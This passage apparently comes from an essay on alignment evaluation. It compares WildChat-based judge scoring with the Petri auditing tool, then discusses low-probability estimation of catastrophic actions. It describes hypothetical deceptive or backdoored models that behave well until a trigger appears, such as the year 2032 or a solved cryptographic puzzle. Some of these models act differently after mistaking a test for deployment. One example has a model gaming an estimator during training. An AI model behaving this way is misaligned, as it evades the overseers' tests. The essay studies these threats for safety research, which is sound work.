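Even if a synthetic test gives the wrong failure rates, it may still rank systems correctly. Sheahan and Carroll compared the rankings from two very different tests. In the first, 15 models from four companies generated new replies to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, and a judge model flagged replies as misaligned. The second used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that generates conversations designed to elicit serious misbehavior, such as deception or resistance to oversight. Across the 11 models scored on both tests, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

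Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri. WildChat may measure a general tendency that also governs behavior in high-stakes situations, in which case behavior in ordinary conversations is evidence about behavior in dangerous ones. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement shows only that both tests measure general quality. They don't know which explanation is right.

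The models' ages may explain part of the result under either reading. The scores follow similar trends over time in both tests, and any two measures that improve with each generation will both rank newer models above older ones. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the model names in the Petri data from release dates.

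Their judge was an OpenAI model, which might favor other OpenAI models. With a different judge, only five of the 105 pairs among all 15 models changed order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Even if both tests rank the models in the same order, either test's rates could be inaccurate.

### Estimates as a training signal

Researchers working on low-probability estimation dispute that the test distribution has to resemble deployment at all. They want to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that such tiny probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. Their aim is to learn about the worst case, and the average over today's users is a poor guide to it.

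The Alignment Research Center proposes treating a red team as a distribution over inputs rather than a list of attacks. The red team designs inputs that might trigger a catastrophe, and the evaluator estimates the probability of a catastrophe under that distribution, even if no sampled input has caused one. Developers can then train the model to lower this probability, or use it to choose between models. Neither use requires multiplying the probability by the expected number of requests, so it doesn't have to be a forecast of catastrophes in deployment.

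Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. A red team could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice a mistake, such as the wrong president. If the red team instead picks the president's name and many other details at random, some combination may convince the model. A method that examines the model's internals might then detect the danger without anyone finding that combination.

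A listener asked Hilton why a probability under one distribution should represent a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that all adversarial training has this difficulty, since it depends on someone thinking of plausible situations. That is a fair defence of the method as a stress test, but Hilton thereby concedes that the estimated probability isn't a failure rate in use. The Alignment Research Center also accepts that a change in distribution can make such estimates highly uninformative about what happens in practice.

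Estimates of how often a model fails can be too inaccurate for forecasting but still useful for training. If every estimate is 100 times too high, for example, the ranking of two models doesn't change. The Alignment Research Center argues that even rough estimates could expose a model that is only pretending to be safe. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless model should almost never take one by accident, but a deceptive model would sometimes take one deliberately after mistaking a test for deployment.

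Errors that vary between models are more serious, because training can exploit them. In an illustration from the Alignment Research Center, the judge flags an action only if 20 features are all extreme, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being extreme. Multiplying these probabilities as if they were independent gives 10^−40. If the features were always extreme together, the true probability would be 1 in 100. A model trained to lower the estimate might learn to make the features look independent without making the action any rarer, and developers would need a separate test to notice.

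The methods also need improvement, since importance sampling still did better in Wu and Hilton's experiments. And some triggers may lie outside any distribution that a red team can build. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day. The red team couldn't produce the solution in advance, so the estimated probability of catastrophe would be practically zero until the solution appeared.
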